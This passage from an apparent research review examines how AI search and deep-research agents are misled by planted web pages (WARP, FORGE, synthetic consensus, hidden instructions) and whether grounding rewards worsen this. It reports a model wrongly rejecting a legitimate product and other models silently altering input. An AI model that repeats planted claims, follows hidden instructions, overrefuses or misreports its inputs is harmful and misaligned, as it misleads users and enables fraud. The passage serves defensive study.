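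Hidden instructions and hidden evidence used the same invisible parts of the page, so comparing them isolates the effect of the content. On Gemini 3 Flash, instructions succeeded in 2.3% of cases and evidence in 18.2%. Chen and colleagues suggest that safety training has taught models to recognise and refuse orders in web pages, whereas false evidence contains no order to refuse. Their test covered only product recommendations, so the low success rate for instructions does not rule out other attacks. *Security of Deep Research Agents* describes one in which hidden instructions made an agent retrieve a company's confidential data and send it to the attacker.

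Agreement among different pages mattered much more than repetition. Synthetic consensus succeeded against Gemini 3 Flash 39% of the time with one planted source, 55% with two, and 77% with three. Showing the same institutional page two or three times made almost no difference, and neither did moving the planted results lower in the list. This experiment tested only Gemini 3 Flash, the most vulnerable model. The survey reports a similar pattern for agents that search repeatedly, where follow-up searches often dilute a single planted page, but an attacker who can place coordinated entries in the results of every search succeeds much more often.

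Attacks could also change an answer without winning a recommendation. In 15% of the failed citation-chain cases, the answer moved towards the attacker's claim by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Models also assessed the damage poorly. After successful attacks on consumer-technology questions, they gave their own answers an average credibility rating of 0.61 out of 1, while a separate judge that did not know about the attacks gave them 0.30.

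A model can also get a low ASR by rejecting too much. Chen and colleagues examined this with ten questions about OpenClaw, an AI assistant that users can extend by installing "skills". With ordinary search results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave no useful answers and wrongly rejected OpenClaw or its skills in eight cases, while GPT-5.4-mini answered all ten questions reasonably. They then planted three sources recommending an invented skill. Claude refused every time, but GPT-5.4-mini gave the command to install it every time, despite its 0.8% ASR in the main test.

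Claude made no wrongful rejections in four versions of the questions where the skill would only read information, or in eight questions about other developer tools. Its wrongful rejections elsewhere therefore did not reflect a general distrust of unfamiliar software. Still, a model that rejected the real products along with the false one would also have an ASR of zero, so that score alone cannot show whether a model told them apart.

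### Short additions to popular pages

SearchGEO assumes that planted pages reach the search results. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026), Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov of Cornell Tech measured whether such pages would. They studied deep-research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. Their attack, WARP, adds a short text to a page that these agents already use, such as a Reddit thread. The attacker does not need to know exactly what users will ask, because the agents often retrieve the same pages for related questions. One agent retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a group about comparing products.

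The researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems: STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Pages from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook made up 17% to 23% of what the systems retrieved. For each topic, the software added about 13 words promoting an invented product or service to the search snippet of the most frequently retrieved page. It did this inside the experiment, without changing the real web. The addition had no effect unless the agent's own searches returned that page, so exposure and adoption can be separated:

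| System | Runs that retrieved the altered page | Of those, reports that named the invented entity | All reports that named it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, as in the ASR formula based on PoisonedRAG. Counting citations would give a different result, because Co-STORM cited the altered page in every run that retrieved it but named the invented entity in only about half of the resulting reports.

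Thirteen words make up a large part of a short snippet, so the researchers also tested full Reddit threads, adding about 130 words to the end of three threads per topic. The additions made up less than 4% of the text the agents retrieved, but 30% to 53% of exposed reports named the invented entity. Adoption also varied by topic. With the short snippets, an invented roadside-assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of exposed reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in 0% to 30%.

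After an early draft of the study appeared, moderators of medical supplement forums reported that people were already trying to manipulate AI answers through forum pages. The researchers then tested 460 questions adapted from such forums. Co-STORM retrieved the altered text for 21.5% of them, much less often than in the main experiment, because the questions were more varied. When it did retrieve the text, it named a nonexistent compound 46.5% of the time, a rate similar to that in the main experiment. Overall, 10% of reports named the compound.

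These adoption rates come from systems that wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the rates may be lower for newer models. For commercial products, the researchers could count only citations, because a full attack would have required publishing falsehoods on the live web. Pages open to public contributions accounted for 12.1% of citations in Gemini Deep Research and 0.4% in OpenAI Deep Research. An attacker might therefore be able to get content into Gemini's reports, but the 12.1% figure doesn't measure how often Gemini would repeat claims from such pages.

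### Invented products on real pages

*One Polluted Page Is Enough* (Luo and Chen, 2026) tests models with a benchmark called FORGE, which takes real search results about a product and replaces the most prominent real brand with an invented one, leaving nearly everything else unchanged. Twelve models received ten pages for each of 225 products, mostly in Chinese. With the top three pages altered, the share of answers that recommended the invented brand ranged from 13.3% to 73.8%. When models recommended it, they put it first 57% of the time.

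Models rank very differently in FORGE and SearchGEO, so a model's resistance to one kind of planted page is a poor guide to its resistance to another. Gemini 3 Flash was the most vulnerable model in SearchGEO but the most resistant in FORGE, where it recommended the invented brand in 13.3% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never recommended the attacker's choice in SearchGEO but recommended the invented brand in 49.8% of FORGE cases. The tests differ in language, in the questions and in whether the model can search again, so no single cause is certain. One likely reason is that SearchGEO uses pages written for the attack, which Claude often identified as possibly coordinated, while FORGE's default pages are real reviews with the brand name changed. When Luo and Chen replaced the page text with entirely invented reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that recommended fewer fake brands.

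A single altered page rarely worked unless it came first in the results. In a smaller test on digital products, one altered page in first place put the invented brand in 27% of answers from the two most vulnerable models. In any lower position, it worked only 1% to 4% of the time across the six open models tested. Position made no difference in SearchGEO, but that test moved three mutually supporting results together, while a lone page lower down had to compete with nine pages naming real brands.

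The models' prior knowledge also mattered. Invented brands appeared in 82% of answers about restaurants but 23% of those about phones and computers. Luo and Chen asked six models to recommend brands without any pages, and found that attacks succeeded more often in categories where those recommendations differed. This fits the earlier finding that models follow the text when their own knowledge is limited.

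Reasoning did not help on average. Turning it on raised the rate of recommending the invented brand by 18 percentage points for one small model and 9 for another. But when models noticed the brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. Brief reasoning seems to draw a model's attention to the brand without leading it to check whether the brand is real.

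Models that recommended the fake brand also tended to add praise that no page contained, such as claims that it was popular in technical forums. A grounding reward would discourage this added praise, because the pages do not support it, but it would not discourage recommending the brand.

A different attack with the same name, *FORGE* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), targets how deep-research agents plan their work. Its planted documents steer an agent's follow-up questions, so an early false premise can shape later searches. With five planted documents, the attack scored 26.4% on a measure that weights each contaminated claim in the agent's report by its type.

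### True pages that answer a different question

An attacker may be able to manipulate an answer using only true information. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed one detail in each test question so that it had a different correct answer. They asked the agent the original question, but added pages to its search results that contained the altered question and its answer. In one example, the original question asks how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009, and the planted page correctly gives the number for 2001 to 2009.

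The study tested three models on four sets of 100 difficult questions, adding ten planted pages per question that competed with the genuine results for places in the top ten. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average. The largest drop was on one set where Tongyi DeepResearch, an open search agent, fell from 69.3% to 52.0% and gave the planted answer 27% of the time. All three models gave planted answers on every set, at rates from 5% to 36%. Some of these replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway, so the drop in accuracy can understate the planted pages' influence.

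The results suggest that the models fail to compare the page with the question. Tongyi DeepResearch gave the planted answer more often when the page appeared late in its search (15%) than early (9%). It also did so more often when the page gave the answer in a labelled field (23%) than in ordinary prose (19%). On the set where Tongyi DeepResearch lost the most accuracy, it opened at least one planted page in 74 of 100 runs, while Gemini 3 Flash did so in only 2 and lost 3.3 points. Telling GPT-5 mini to check what each piece of evidence supported reduced its use of planted answers from 20.7% to 14.3%.

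Because the pages are true, they can also help. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy on one question set rose from 43.0% to 52.3% after the researchers added them, and in at least one case it used the planted answer as a clue to the right one. When people checked 40 of the planted answers, all were wrong for the original question, as intended, but only 34 could be confirmed as correct for the altered one, so some of the pages may not be true.

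A check for false statements would pass these pages, and a filter for unreliable publishers might too. A company could exploit this by publishing accurate pages about a product that meets most of a shopper's requirements but fails one. Preventing the error requires the strict kind of grounding check, which compares the evidence with the exact question.

### Attackers who adapt

Most of these experiments used attack methods fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker can change a page that fails. In *The Web Doesn't Sit Still*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) simulated this with a model that wrote forged documents, observed how search agents responded, and revised its methods over three rounds. They tested five models on three question sets and counted an attack as successful if the agent adopted the forged evidence or gave up because it could not resolve the contradiction.

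By this measure, the stronger of two fixed attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time on average. Its success rate fell to 37.5% when the researchers added descriptions of known attacks to the agents' instructions. The evolving attacks succeeded 60.5% to 64.9% of the time even when the agents had descriptions of the current methods. A defence that works against fixed attacks may therefore fail once the attacker adapts to it.

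Much of the evolving attacks' success came from agents giving up. In the first round, before the agents had any descriptions, they adopted forged evidence in about 27% of cases and gave up in 48%. Under the stronger fixed attack, they adopted forged evidence in about 51% of cases. The study is therefore better evidence that adaptive attackers can stop an agent from answering than that they can make it repeat a false claim they chose.

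It is still a reason to be cautious about very low scores. SearchGEO's 0.3% for hidden instructions comes from one prepared set of texts, and developers have had longer to train against hidden instructions than against other kinds of attack. An attacker who kept revising the texts would probably do better.

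## The argument that grounding rewards make models easier to manipulate

The argument that grounding rewards create a weakness has four premises:

1. The reward pays for agreement with the page, whether or not the page is true.
2. Training gives the model no cue for telling a manipulated page from an honest one.
3. The habit the model learns carries over to live web pages.
4. Attackers can get their pages retrieved.

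If all four premises hold, a model trained with a grounding reward is easier to manipulate than the same model trained without it. Most models already repeat many false claims they read, so the argument works only if training with the reward makes them do so more often.

### When the page and the model's memory disagree

Suppose a page answers a question correctly 95% of the time, the model's memory is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent.

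| | Memory is right | Memory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Page is right** | 85.5% | 9.5% |
| **Page is wrong** | 4.5% | 0.5% |

If we ignore the rare cases where both are wrong, the two conflict on 14% of questions. The page is right in about 68% of these conflicts (9.5 of the 14 percentage points), so a model that knows nothing else about the page should follow it.

Now suppose attackers target the question and pages are right only half the time. The page alone is right in 5% of cases and memory alone in 45%, so the page is right in just 10% of conflicts. The model should now keep its own answer. In general, if the page is right with probability p and memory with probability m, following the page is the better bet when

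p × (1 − m) > (1 − p) × m,

which simplifies to p > m. Here the best policy flips once pages are right less than 90% of the time.

A reward for truth would reverse the model's policy of following the page, but only if the training data include attacked questions. On those questions, following the page earns 0.50 on average and answering from memory earns 0.90. A reward for agreement with the page would not reverse the policy, because following the page earns the full reward whether or not the question is attacked.

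Pham Van and Tran (2026) prove a general version of this in *Don't Pick a Winner*. When expected score is plotted against the share of right pages, any rule fixed in advance gives a straight line, and the best achievable score is a convex curve that never drops below any such line. In the example, always following the page scores p, always using memory scores 0.90, and the best policy scores whichever is higher.

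Detecting a conflict between a supplied text and a model's own knowledge does not show which is right. Pham Van and Tran tested AdaCAD, a method that gives the text more influence the more the model's predictions with it differ from those without it. When the text was false, this difference was about the same whether or not the model, Llama 3.1 8B, knew the right answer (an average of 0.375 when it did and 0.367 when it did not). On questions the model could answer correctly without a text, it gave wrong answers for 70% of the false texts with AdaCAD and 20% without it. AdaCAD changes how a model generates text and involves no training, but these results show how much a built-in preference for the text can increase errors when the text is false.

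### Does the reward pay for agreement regardless of truth?

Premise 1 is true as stated for Context-DPO and for CANOE's counterfactual items. It is only partly true for designs that also score correctness, and it is false for CTRL-RAG's combined reward, which is zero for a faithful but wrong answer.

Defenders of grounding rewards can object that, in training, answers that agree with their sources are usually also true. Most training pages are honest, so a model that learns to read them closely also becomes more accurate. *GRACE* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning over supplied texts, supports this. Rewarding a small Qwen3 model only for its final answers improved the answers but lowered its faithfulness score from 67.7 to 63.6. Adding a reward for faithful reasoning steps improved both. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) likewise found that search agents trained only on outcomes could score well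 while their reasoning departed from what they had read.

These are good reasons to use a grounding reward, but they don't refute the premise. Agreement with the texts coincides with truth because the texts are accurate, and an attacker changes the texts.

Some newer rewards depend on whether a text contains enough information to answer a question, not on whether the text is true. *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* (2026) pairs each question with one text that is sufficient to answer it and one that is not. The model earns a reward for abstaining when the text is insufficient. When the text is sufficient, a correct answer earns the most, and an incorrect answer still earns more than abstaining. A planted directory that lists 555-0199 as Larkfield's helpline looks sufficient, so a model trained this way would learn to answer from it.

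### Does training give the model a cue?

Premise 2 is too strong if taken literally, because planted pages often have visible flaws and models learn a lot about scams from their original training text. The argument requires only the weaker claim that the reward gives the model no reason to use what it notices.

Suppose attackers target one training question in ten with pages that are right half the time and carry a recognisable sign, such as a newly registered domain. The other numbers are unchanged, and two wrong answers never match.

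| Policy | Average reward for truth | Average reward for agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Always follow the page | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| Use memory when the sign appears | 0.945 | 0.945 |

A reward for truth slightly rewards the model for learning to recognize the sign of a manipulated page, but a reward for agreeing with the page penalizes it for learning this, because an answer from memory often contradicts the page.

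The best evidence against premise 2 comes from recent commercial models. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models invented scenarios in which two sources disagreed and the text described how often each had been right before. Swapping the two track records moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by 100 percentage points, the largest possible change, and Kimi K2.6's by 88. If these models were trained with grounding rewards, the rewards did not stop them from weighing sources.

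Other models identified the better source but gave it little or no weight. Qwen3.8-27B identified it 99.5% of the time, yet the swap did not change its choices. GPT-5.4 identified it every time, and its choices shifted by 6 points, although they depended strongly on whether reports rested on independent evidence. The test was also easier than the web in one important way, because it provided a record of past accuracy, which a fraudster's directory does not come with.

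Models often fail to act on signs of unreliability in the content. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, showed six models a workplace discussion in which one participant backed a dissenting estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error dozens of times too narrow for a survey of 2,400 people. When asked to review the margin-of-error claim alone, every model caught the flaw at least 95% of the time. Yet across the three subjects tested, impossible statistics in a discussion gained about 74% of the extra influence that valid ones did. Claude Opus 4.5 questioned the narrow margin in 15% of its reasoning traces, and in 65% of those it endorsed the source anyway. Telling models exactly what to check sometimes lowered their trust in the impossible statistics, but it also lowered their trust in valid ones.

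The closest support for premise 2 comes from Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*. They used preference training to teach Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, when to change its answer after a source contradicted it. The training labels did not depend on whether the source was reliable. As they put more weight on accepting corrections, the model accepted good and bad sources together:

| Weight on accepting corrections | Accepts a reliable source | Rejects a source that is right only half the time |
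|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 67% | 52% |
| 0 | 0% | 85% |
| 0.5 | 54% | 30% |
| 1 | 83% | 3% |
| 2 | 97% | 0% |

The untrained model could partly tell the two sources apart, and the training removed that ability. This is the mechanism in the argument, except that the sources were short statements that gave their own reliability, and the reward was for accepting corrections rather than for grounding. The result makes premise 2 plausible for grounding rewards but does not establish it.

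### Does the habit carry over to live pages?

Passages used to train faithfulness often look nothing like the web. A passage may be a single paragraph with no address, publisher or competing pages, and some edited passages are absurd. A model could learn to obey the text in such exercises but behave differently when it searches. Yang and Yeung's findings on transfer make this a serious objection. After they trained the model on reliability figures written as decimals, it was 81% accurate with percentages but only 43% accurate when the same information appeared as counts such as "3 of 4 cases".

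Other results suggest broader transfer. Bi and colleagues found that Context-DPO made models more faithful to the context they were given beyond its own dataset, on edited passages from Natural Questions and on instructions to treat altered facts as true. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that models trained on good behaviour in one context repeated it where it was wrong, with examples from privacy and physical safety. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), models learned to act on messages by submitting forms or making payments. Training on genuine requests alone made a model more willing to act.

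None of these experiments tracks the effect of a grounding reward from training to live search. Training most resembles live search for agents such as those trained with CaRR, which read live web pages during training, and least resembles it for models trained on isolated false passages. Training on isolated passages also comes closest to rewarding agreement alone, so premise 3 is least certain for the methods that best fit premise 1.

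### Can attackers get their pages retrieved?

Premise 4 has the most direct support, because the agents in the WARP experiments retrieved the altered page in more than half of their runs. The main objection is that search engines filter out many bad pages and correct pages crowd out others, which sharply reduced PoisonedRAG's success. This protects popular questions better than obscure ones, and attackers can choose which questions to target.

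The harm is also limited by how often the model retrieves the planted page. If it retrieves the page for only one traveller in a hundred, training that makes it repeat the page's claim 80% of the time instead of 60% raises the attack success rate only from 0.6% to 0.8%.

### Reporting what a page says

A model can report a claim without endorsing it. If a fraudster owns the number 555-0199, the statement "A directory called Airline Helplines lists 555-0199" is still true, but "Larkfield's number is 555-0199" is false. Both statements are faithful to the page, so a grounding reward does not force a model to endorse what it reads.

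The reward also does little to encourage answers that name their source. If it checks only for the expected short answer, naming the source earns no credit. A stricter check helps when the page attributes the claim to somebody, because "a senator said the app is dangerous" does not support "the app is dangerous". But the planted directory states the number without attributing it to anyone, so an answer passes the check whether or not it names the directory.

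Models often drop attributions. In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM questions about documents on the proposed US ban of TikTok. Twelve of the 40 responses contained unsupported material. The errors were mostly interpretations the tools added or people's opinions restated as fact, and few were invented facts. The sample is too small to give a reliable rate, but the pattern appeared in all three tools.

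Readers may also miss the distinction. In a randomised experiment with 4,927 US adults, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) found that reference links raised trust in AI answers by the same amount whether or not the links were valid. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) found that even random citations raised trust, although trust was lower when participants checked them. Naming the directory would help a traveller who looks it up, but someone stranded at an airport would probably just call the number.

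### Questions the model knows nothing about

A model that doesn't know Larkfield's number will probably defer to the planted page no matter how its developers trained it. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), as alterations to texts became more extreme, a model quickly began rejecting those about facts it knew well, but it kept agreeing more than 70% of the time with those about facts it knew weakly or not at all.

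Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Not to Trust?*, give an exact limit on a model's accuracy when some of the text it is given is wrong. They want a model to answer correctly whether the text is right or wrong, which they call situated faithfulness. When the text is wrong, the model can do no better than its own memory. If half the texts are right, and the model's memory is right a fraction m of the time, its overall accuracy cannot exceed (1 + m) ÷ 2. That limit is 95% for a model whose memory is right 90% of the time and 50% for one that knows nothing.

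Trusting a web page can be more accurate than trusting the model's memory, even when some pages have been manipulated. If memory is right only 10% of the time and pages are right half the time, only the page is right in 45% of cases and only memory is right in 5%. When exactly one of them is right, it is therefore the page 90% of the time, so a grounding reward cannot do much damage by teaching the model to prefer the page to its memory.

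This objection succeeds against the simplest version of the argument, that the reward makes a model override correct memories. But a model can also search again, or tell the traveller that it could not confirm the number. Pham Van and Tran show that if the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one, a model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A wrong helpline number can do far more harm than a right one does good, so the threshold should be higher. Ground-GRPO gives a bonus for attempting an answer even when the publisher is doubtful. This could make a model less willing to abstain, which would harm the traveller even though the model had no correct memory of the number.

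### Counting errors of invention

Ungrounded models make things up, so a fair comparison must count invented errors as well as copied ones. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured unsupported claims in 950 difficult conversations about law, research, medicine and coding. Claude Opus 4.5 had a rate of about 60% without web search and 30% with it. On the FActScore test, OpenAI measured a hallucination rate of 3.7% for gpt-5-thinking without browsing and 1.0% with it.

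These figures compare models with and without web pages, so they show how much the pages help but not how much a grounding reward adds. HalluHard's citation check tests whether the cited source exists and supports the claim. A claim copied accurately from a false page would pass, so the measure counts fabricated claims and misses successful manipulation.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, counted how often models ignored a supplied text that contradicted their memory, and how often they followed the text but took a wrong answer from it. On questions from SQuAD, a reading test, a method that strengthens the text's influence while the model writes cut the first kind of error from 16.4% to 9% but raised the second from 7.1% to 16.4%, so total errors rose slightly. A study that reported only the first kind would have recorded a clear success. Again the method involved no training,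 but a test of grounding rewards could mislead in the same way.

Whether a grounding reward reduces total errors depends on how often false pages appear. Suppose the reward cuts invented answers from 6% to 2% of all questions, but raises the rate at which the model repeats a false page from 50% to 80%. It then removes 4 errors per 100 questions overall and adds 30 per 100 questions on which a false page appears. Total errors fall if false pages appear for fewer than about 13 questions in 100, and on the web as a whole they may well be rarer than that. But if the planted directory appears for 30 of every 100 travellers who ask about Larkfield, the reward prevents 4 wrong numbers and adds 9.

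The two errors also differ in their consequences. An invented number such as 555-0117 probably reaches a stranger or nobody, while the planted number reaches the fraudster. A grounding reward could therefore reduce errors and still increase the harm.

### When following the document is right

If a user asks for a summary of the planted directory, the summary should include 555-0199. A model that silently replaced it with the real number would misreport the page, and the user might need to know exactly what the page said, for instance to report the fraud.

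Models do make this opposite error. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh et al., 2026) reports that models trained to be safe often altered unsafe or sensitive material in their input without telling the user. Larger models did this more often, and preference training made the changes more common and harder to see. Grounding rewards are a sensible remedy, and training models to distrust documents in general would make the problem worse.

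The objection narrows the argument to questions about the world. "What number does this page list?" and "What is Larkfield's number?" can have different correct answers, and a reward that scores both by agreement with the page trains the model to treat them alike. Training data can distinguish the two kinds of question. *When Context Misleads* (2026) describes a method in which a model is given worked examples of a rule, sometimes with wording that makes the rule hypothetical or not in force. The model earns credit for applying the rule only when it governs the question.

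### What the argument predicts

The argument concerns what a reward changes, so the right test starts from one model and trains copies of it on the same questions and pages. One copy gets a reward for agreement and another gets a reward for truth, while a third stays untrained. Comparing ChatGPT with Gemini cannot settle the matter, because they differ in too many other ways. If the argument is correct, such a test should find that:

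- the copy trained for agreement repeats false pages more often than the untrained copy, above all on questions that the untrained copy answers correctly from memory;
- the gap between the agreement and truth rewards is small when all the training pages are honest and grows as false ones are added;
- changing a page's publisher from a reliable one to an unreliable one affects the agreement-trained copy's answers less than it did before training;
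- on questions where the model knows nothing, the main change is that it abstains or searches again less often.

The strongest evidence against the argument would be a copy that, after grounding training, made better use of true pages and was no more likely to repeat false ones. This result would have to hold on questions the model could already answer, with realistic pages and with attackers who revise their methods. It would mean that the model had learned to read more carefully without becoming more credulous. In Yang and Yeung's experiment the two rose and fell together, which suggests that this is hard to achieve when the reward ignores reliability.

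Some results would refute only part of the argument. If the trained copy repeated false claims from isolated passages but not from pages it found through search, the habit would not have carried over to search, and premise 3 would be false. If it repeated more false claims but was still influenced as much by who published a page, the damage would have occurred because it relied more on pages in general, not because it had become less able to tell them apart.

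## What training does to a model's resistance to false pages

Tests of faithfulness often give a model a false passage and count it as a success when the model repeats the passage's false answer. A fraudster wants the same result, so the scores also show how easily a model can be misled. Published results on grounding rewards are therefore evidence about manipulation, even though the goal of the research was to make models more faithful.

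### Faithfulness scores as a measure of manipulation

Bi and colleagues tested Context-DPO, which trains a model to prefer the answer in an edited passage, on their own benchmark, ConFiQA. Its simplest task has 6,000 questions, each with a passage containing one false fact about a well-known subject. They counted how often a response gave the true answer, and how often it gave the false one without denying it or also mentioning the true one. This directly tests a grounding reward, because the two versions of each model differ only in whether they had Context-DPO training.

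| Model | False answers before training | False answers after | True answers before training | True answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5% | 92.3% | 25.6% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8% | 69.7% | 44.3% | 12.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3% | 78.6% | 40.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0% | 74.3% | 43.3% | 11.6% |

After the training, Qwen2 gave the false answer three times as often. Its true answers fell by about 32 percentage points, so the training made it stop giving the true answer on at least that share of the questions. In a harder task, where every link in a chain of two to four facts was false, its false answers rose from 10.0% to 54.9%.

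Fine-tuning Qwen2 on the false answers alone, without the true ones as rejected alternatives, had almost no effect (24.8%). This suggests that most of the effect came from marking the true answer as worse. Rejected answers may not be essential, though. When Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on different data without rejected answers, its agreement with ConFiQA's false passages rose by 12 points.

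A prompt also had a large effect. It presented the passage as somebody's statement, with a question about what that person thought and an instruction to keep to the text. With this prompt and no training, Qwen2 gave the false answer 58.0% of the time. But the prompt changes the question to one about what a source said, which makes the false answer the correct reply. Context-DPO produced a higher rate of false answers on questions about the world itself.

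On the edited passages from Natural Questions, training raised the share of Llama 3 8B's responses containing the false answer from 60.7% to 98.4% and lowered the share containing the true answer from 69.5% to 8.5%. The figures before training add up to 130%, so at least 30% of the untrained model's responses contained both answers. After training, at most 8.5% could have. Some of the two-answer responses that training removed may have reported what the passage said and warned that it was wrong. Such a warning would help a traveller given 555-0199, but its loss counts as an improvement on this measure.

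Bi and colleagues checked whether the training harmed factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Qwen2 scored 42.8% before training and 43.0% after. That test included no passages, so it shows that the model kept its knowledge but not whether it would rely on that knowledge when given a false page.

### Better reading or more belief?

If a model gives more false answers only because it reads more carefully, it should also give more correct answers when the passage is true. Si and colleagues tested CANOE and Context-DPO on ConFiQA, on a version of ConFiQA with true passages, and on four ordinary question sets with retrieved documents. The table shows how often responses contained the expected answer, which for ConFiQA's false passages is the false answer.

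| Model and training | False passages | True passages | Retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, untrained | 58.2% | 59.3% | 44.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Context-DPO | 72.9% | 59.5% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, CANOE | 80.9% | 84.9% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 61.0% | 68.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Context-DPO | 70.6% | 78.2% | 43.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, CANOE | 75.2% | 83.5% | 50.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, untrained | 47.3% | 61.4% | 51.2% |
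| Qwen2.5 14B, CANOE | 87.4% | 88.5% | 54.6% |

Context-DPO made Llama 3 follow false passages about 15 points more often without improving its use of true ones. With Qwen2.5 7B, the use of both true and false passages rose by about 10 points. CANOE produced large gains on true passages and smaller gains on retrieved documents, but it also made all three models easier to mislead. Before training, the 14B model resisted false passages better than the 7B model from the same family, but after CANOE it followed them more often.

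These scores combine three ConFiQA tasks and are based on a different way of counting answers than Bi and colleagues used, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable. Neither team treated resistance to false pages as a goal in its tests. Si and colleagues did find that CANOE preserved the models' accuracy at answering without any text, but that check has the same limitation as the one on TruthfulQA.

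Training on true passages alone may also make a model more credulous. Llama 3 averaged 51.9% over five groups of tests before training, 73.1% after training with the full CANOE method, and 67.8% when Si and colleagues replaced CANOE's counterfactual training items with true ones. Three of the five groups use false passages. If training on true items improved the other two scores as much as the full method did, the model's agreement with false passages rose by about 16 points, compared with 24.5 under the full method. This is only an estimate, because the average doesn't show the separate scores. If it is right, true passages account for much of the effect, since they give a model practice at following a text but not at rejecting one.

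Pushing a model towards a text can also make it read the text less accurately, as the FaithfulRAG error counts for SQuAD showed. Zhang and colleagues found the same trade-off across two question sets, both with prompts that stress the passage and with decoding methods, which change how the model chooses its next word. On average, errors of ignoring the passage fell by 6.4 points and wrong answers taken from it rose by 6.65. (Their summary gives these two figures the other way round.)

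None of these methods involves training. The answer scored as correct appears to be the one in the edited passage, so some of the answers counted as errors for "ignoring" the passage were true. One decoding method lowered accuracy even on unedited passages from SQuAD, from 95.2% to 91.1%. FaithfulRAG itself has the model write down what it already knows and compare this with the passage before answering, which reduced both kinds of error, by 6.8 and 1.6 points.

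### What an outcome reward changes

An outcome reward gives a model no credit for repeating a false page. Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) tested in *EchoSpec* whether agents trained with this kind of reward resist false pages. The agents answered 1,114 questions, each requiring several facts, by searching a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages. An agent could search up to four times and saw three passages per search. For each question, one passage, the primary source, stated the correct answer. The researchers left it in place and added one, three or eight "echoes", which were paraphrased pages that stated the same false answer without evidence.

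One question asks when the person for whom William Flannery worked as an architect entered the publishing business. That person was William Randolph Hearst, who entered it in 1887. Eight planted pages gave the year as 1890. Search-R1 searched once, read three of these pages and answered 1890 without looking up Hearst.

Yang and colleagues measured how often an agent switched to the false answer on questions it had answered correctly without the planted pages. Across five untrained models and seven agents trained with reinforcement learning, eight differently worded copies of a false page overturned 58% to 73% of the correct answers. Larger models were no safer, with a rate of 61% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters and 63% for one with 32 billion. Repeating an identical page had made almost no difference in SearchGEO, but an agent could mistake these reworded copies for separate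 sources.

To isolate the effect of the outcome reward, they trained three models with it and compared each with its untrained version.

| Model | False answers adopted with eight copies | Runs that found the primary source | Abstentions after the source was deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B, untrained | 62.5% | 5.1% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5 3B, outcome reward | 71.5% | 11.6% | 5.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 58.8% | 7.1% | 49.2% |
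| Qwen2.5 7B, outcome reward | 67.7% | 15.9% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, untrained | 70.0% | 10.8% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, outcome reward | 66.7% | 17.6% | 2.8% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that this training makes agents defer more to repeated claims. They also found that the released version of Search-R1 adopted the false answer four to five percentage points more often than the model it started from. But the evidence for a general effect is weak. Llama became slightly harder to mislead, and so did Qwen2.5 7B when a single page was planted, with its rate of adopting the false answer falling from 41.9% to 35.2%. Before training, Qwen2.5 7B had answered only about 18% of the questions correctly, so its pre-training rates are based on roughly 200 questions. Two training runs with the same recipe also produced rates ranging from 63% to 69%.

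The loss of abstention was much clearer. In three runs with Qwen2.5 7B, abstention on questions with a deleted source fell from 47% to between 3% and 14% within 100 training steps. This happened because wrong answers and abstentions both earn zero reward, so the model could not lower its reward by guessing. The untrained model's abstentions were also poorly targeted. Every model tested abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the source was missing than when it was present.

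Most of the damage occurred when the agent never reached the primary source. With eight copies, the untrained Qwen2.5 7B found the source for 20.1% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. It then adopted the false answer 30.8% of the time, compared with 69.7% when it missed the source. Outcome training raised the share of runs that found the source to 31.2%. If nothing else had changed, the overall rate of false answers would have been

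0.312 × 30.8% + 0.688 × 69.7% = 57.6%,

which is about four points lower than before. Instead it rose to about 67%, because the trained agent adopted the false answer in 81.9% of the runs that missed the source. The training had made it a better searcher but a worse judge of a failed search. Its unwillingness to abstain is a likely reason, since an agent that has found only planted pages and must answer will usually repeat them.

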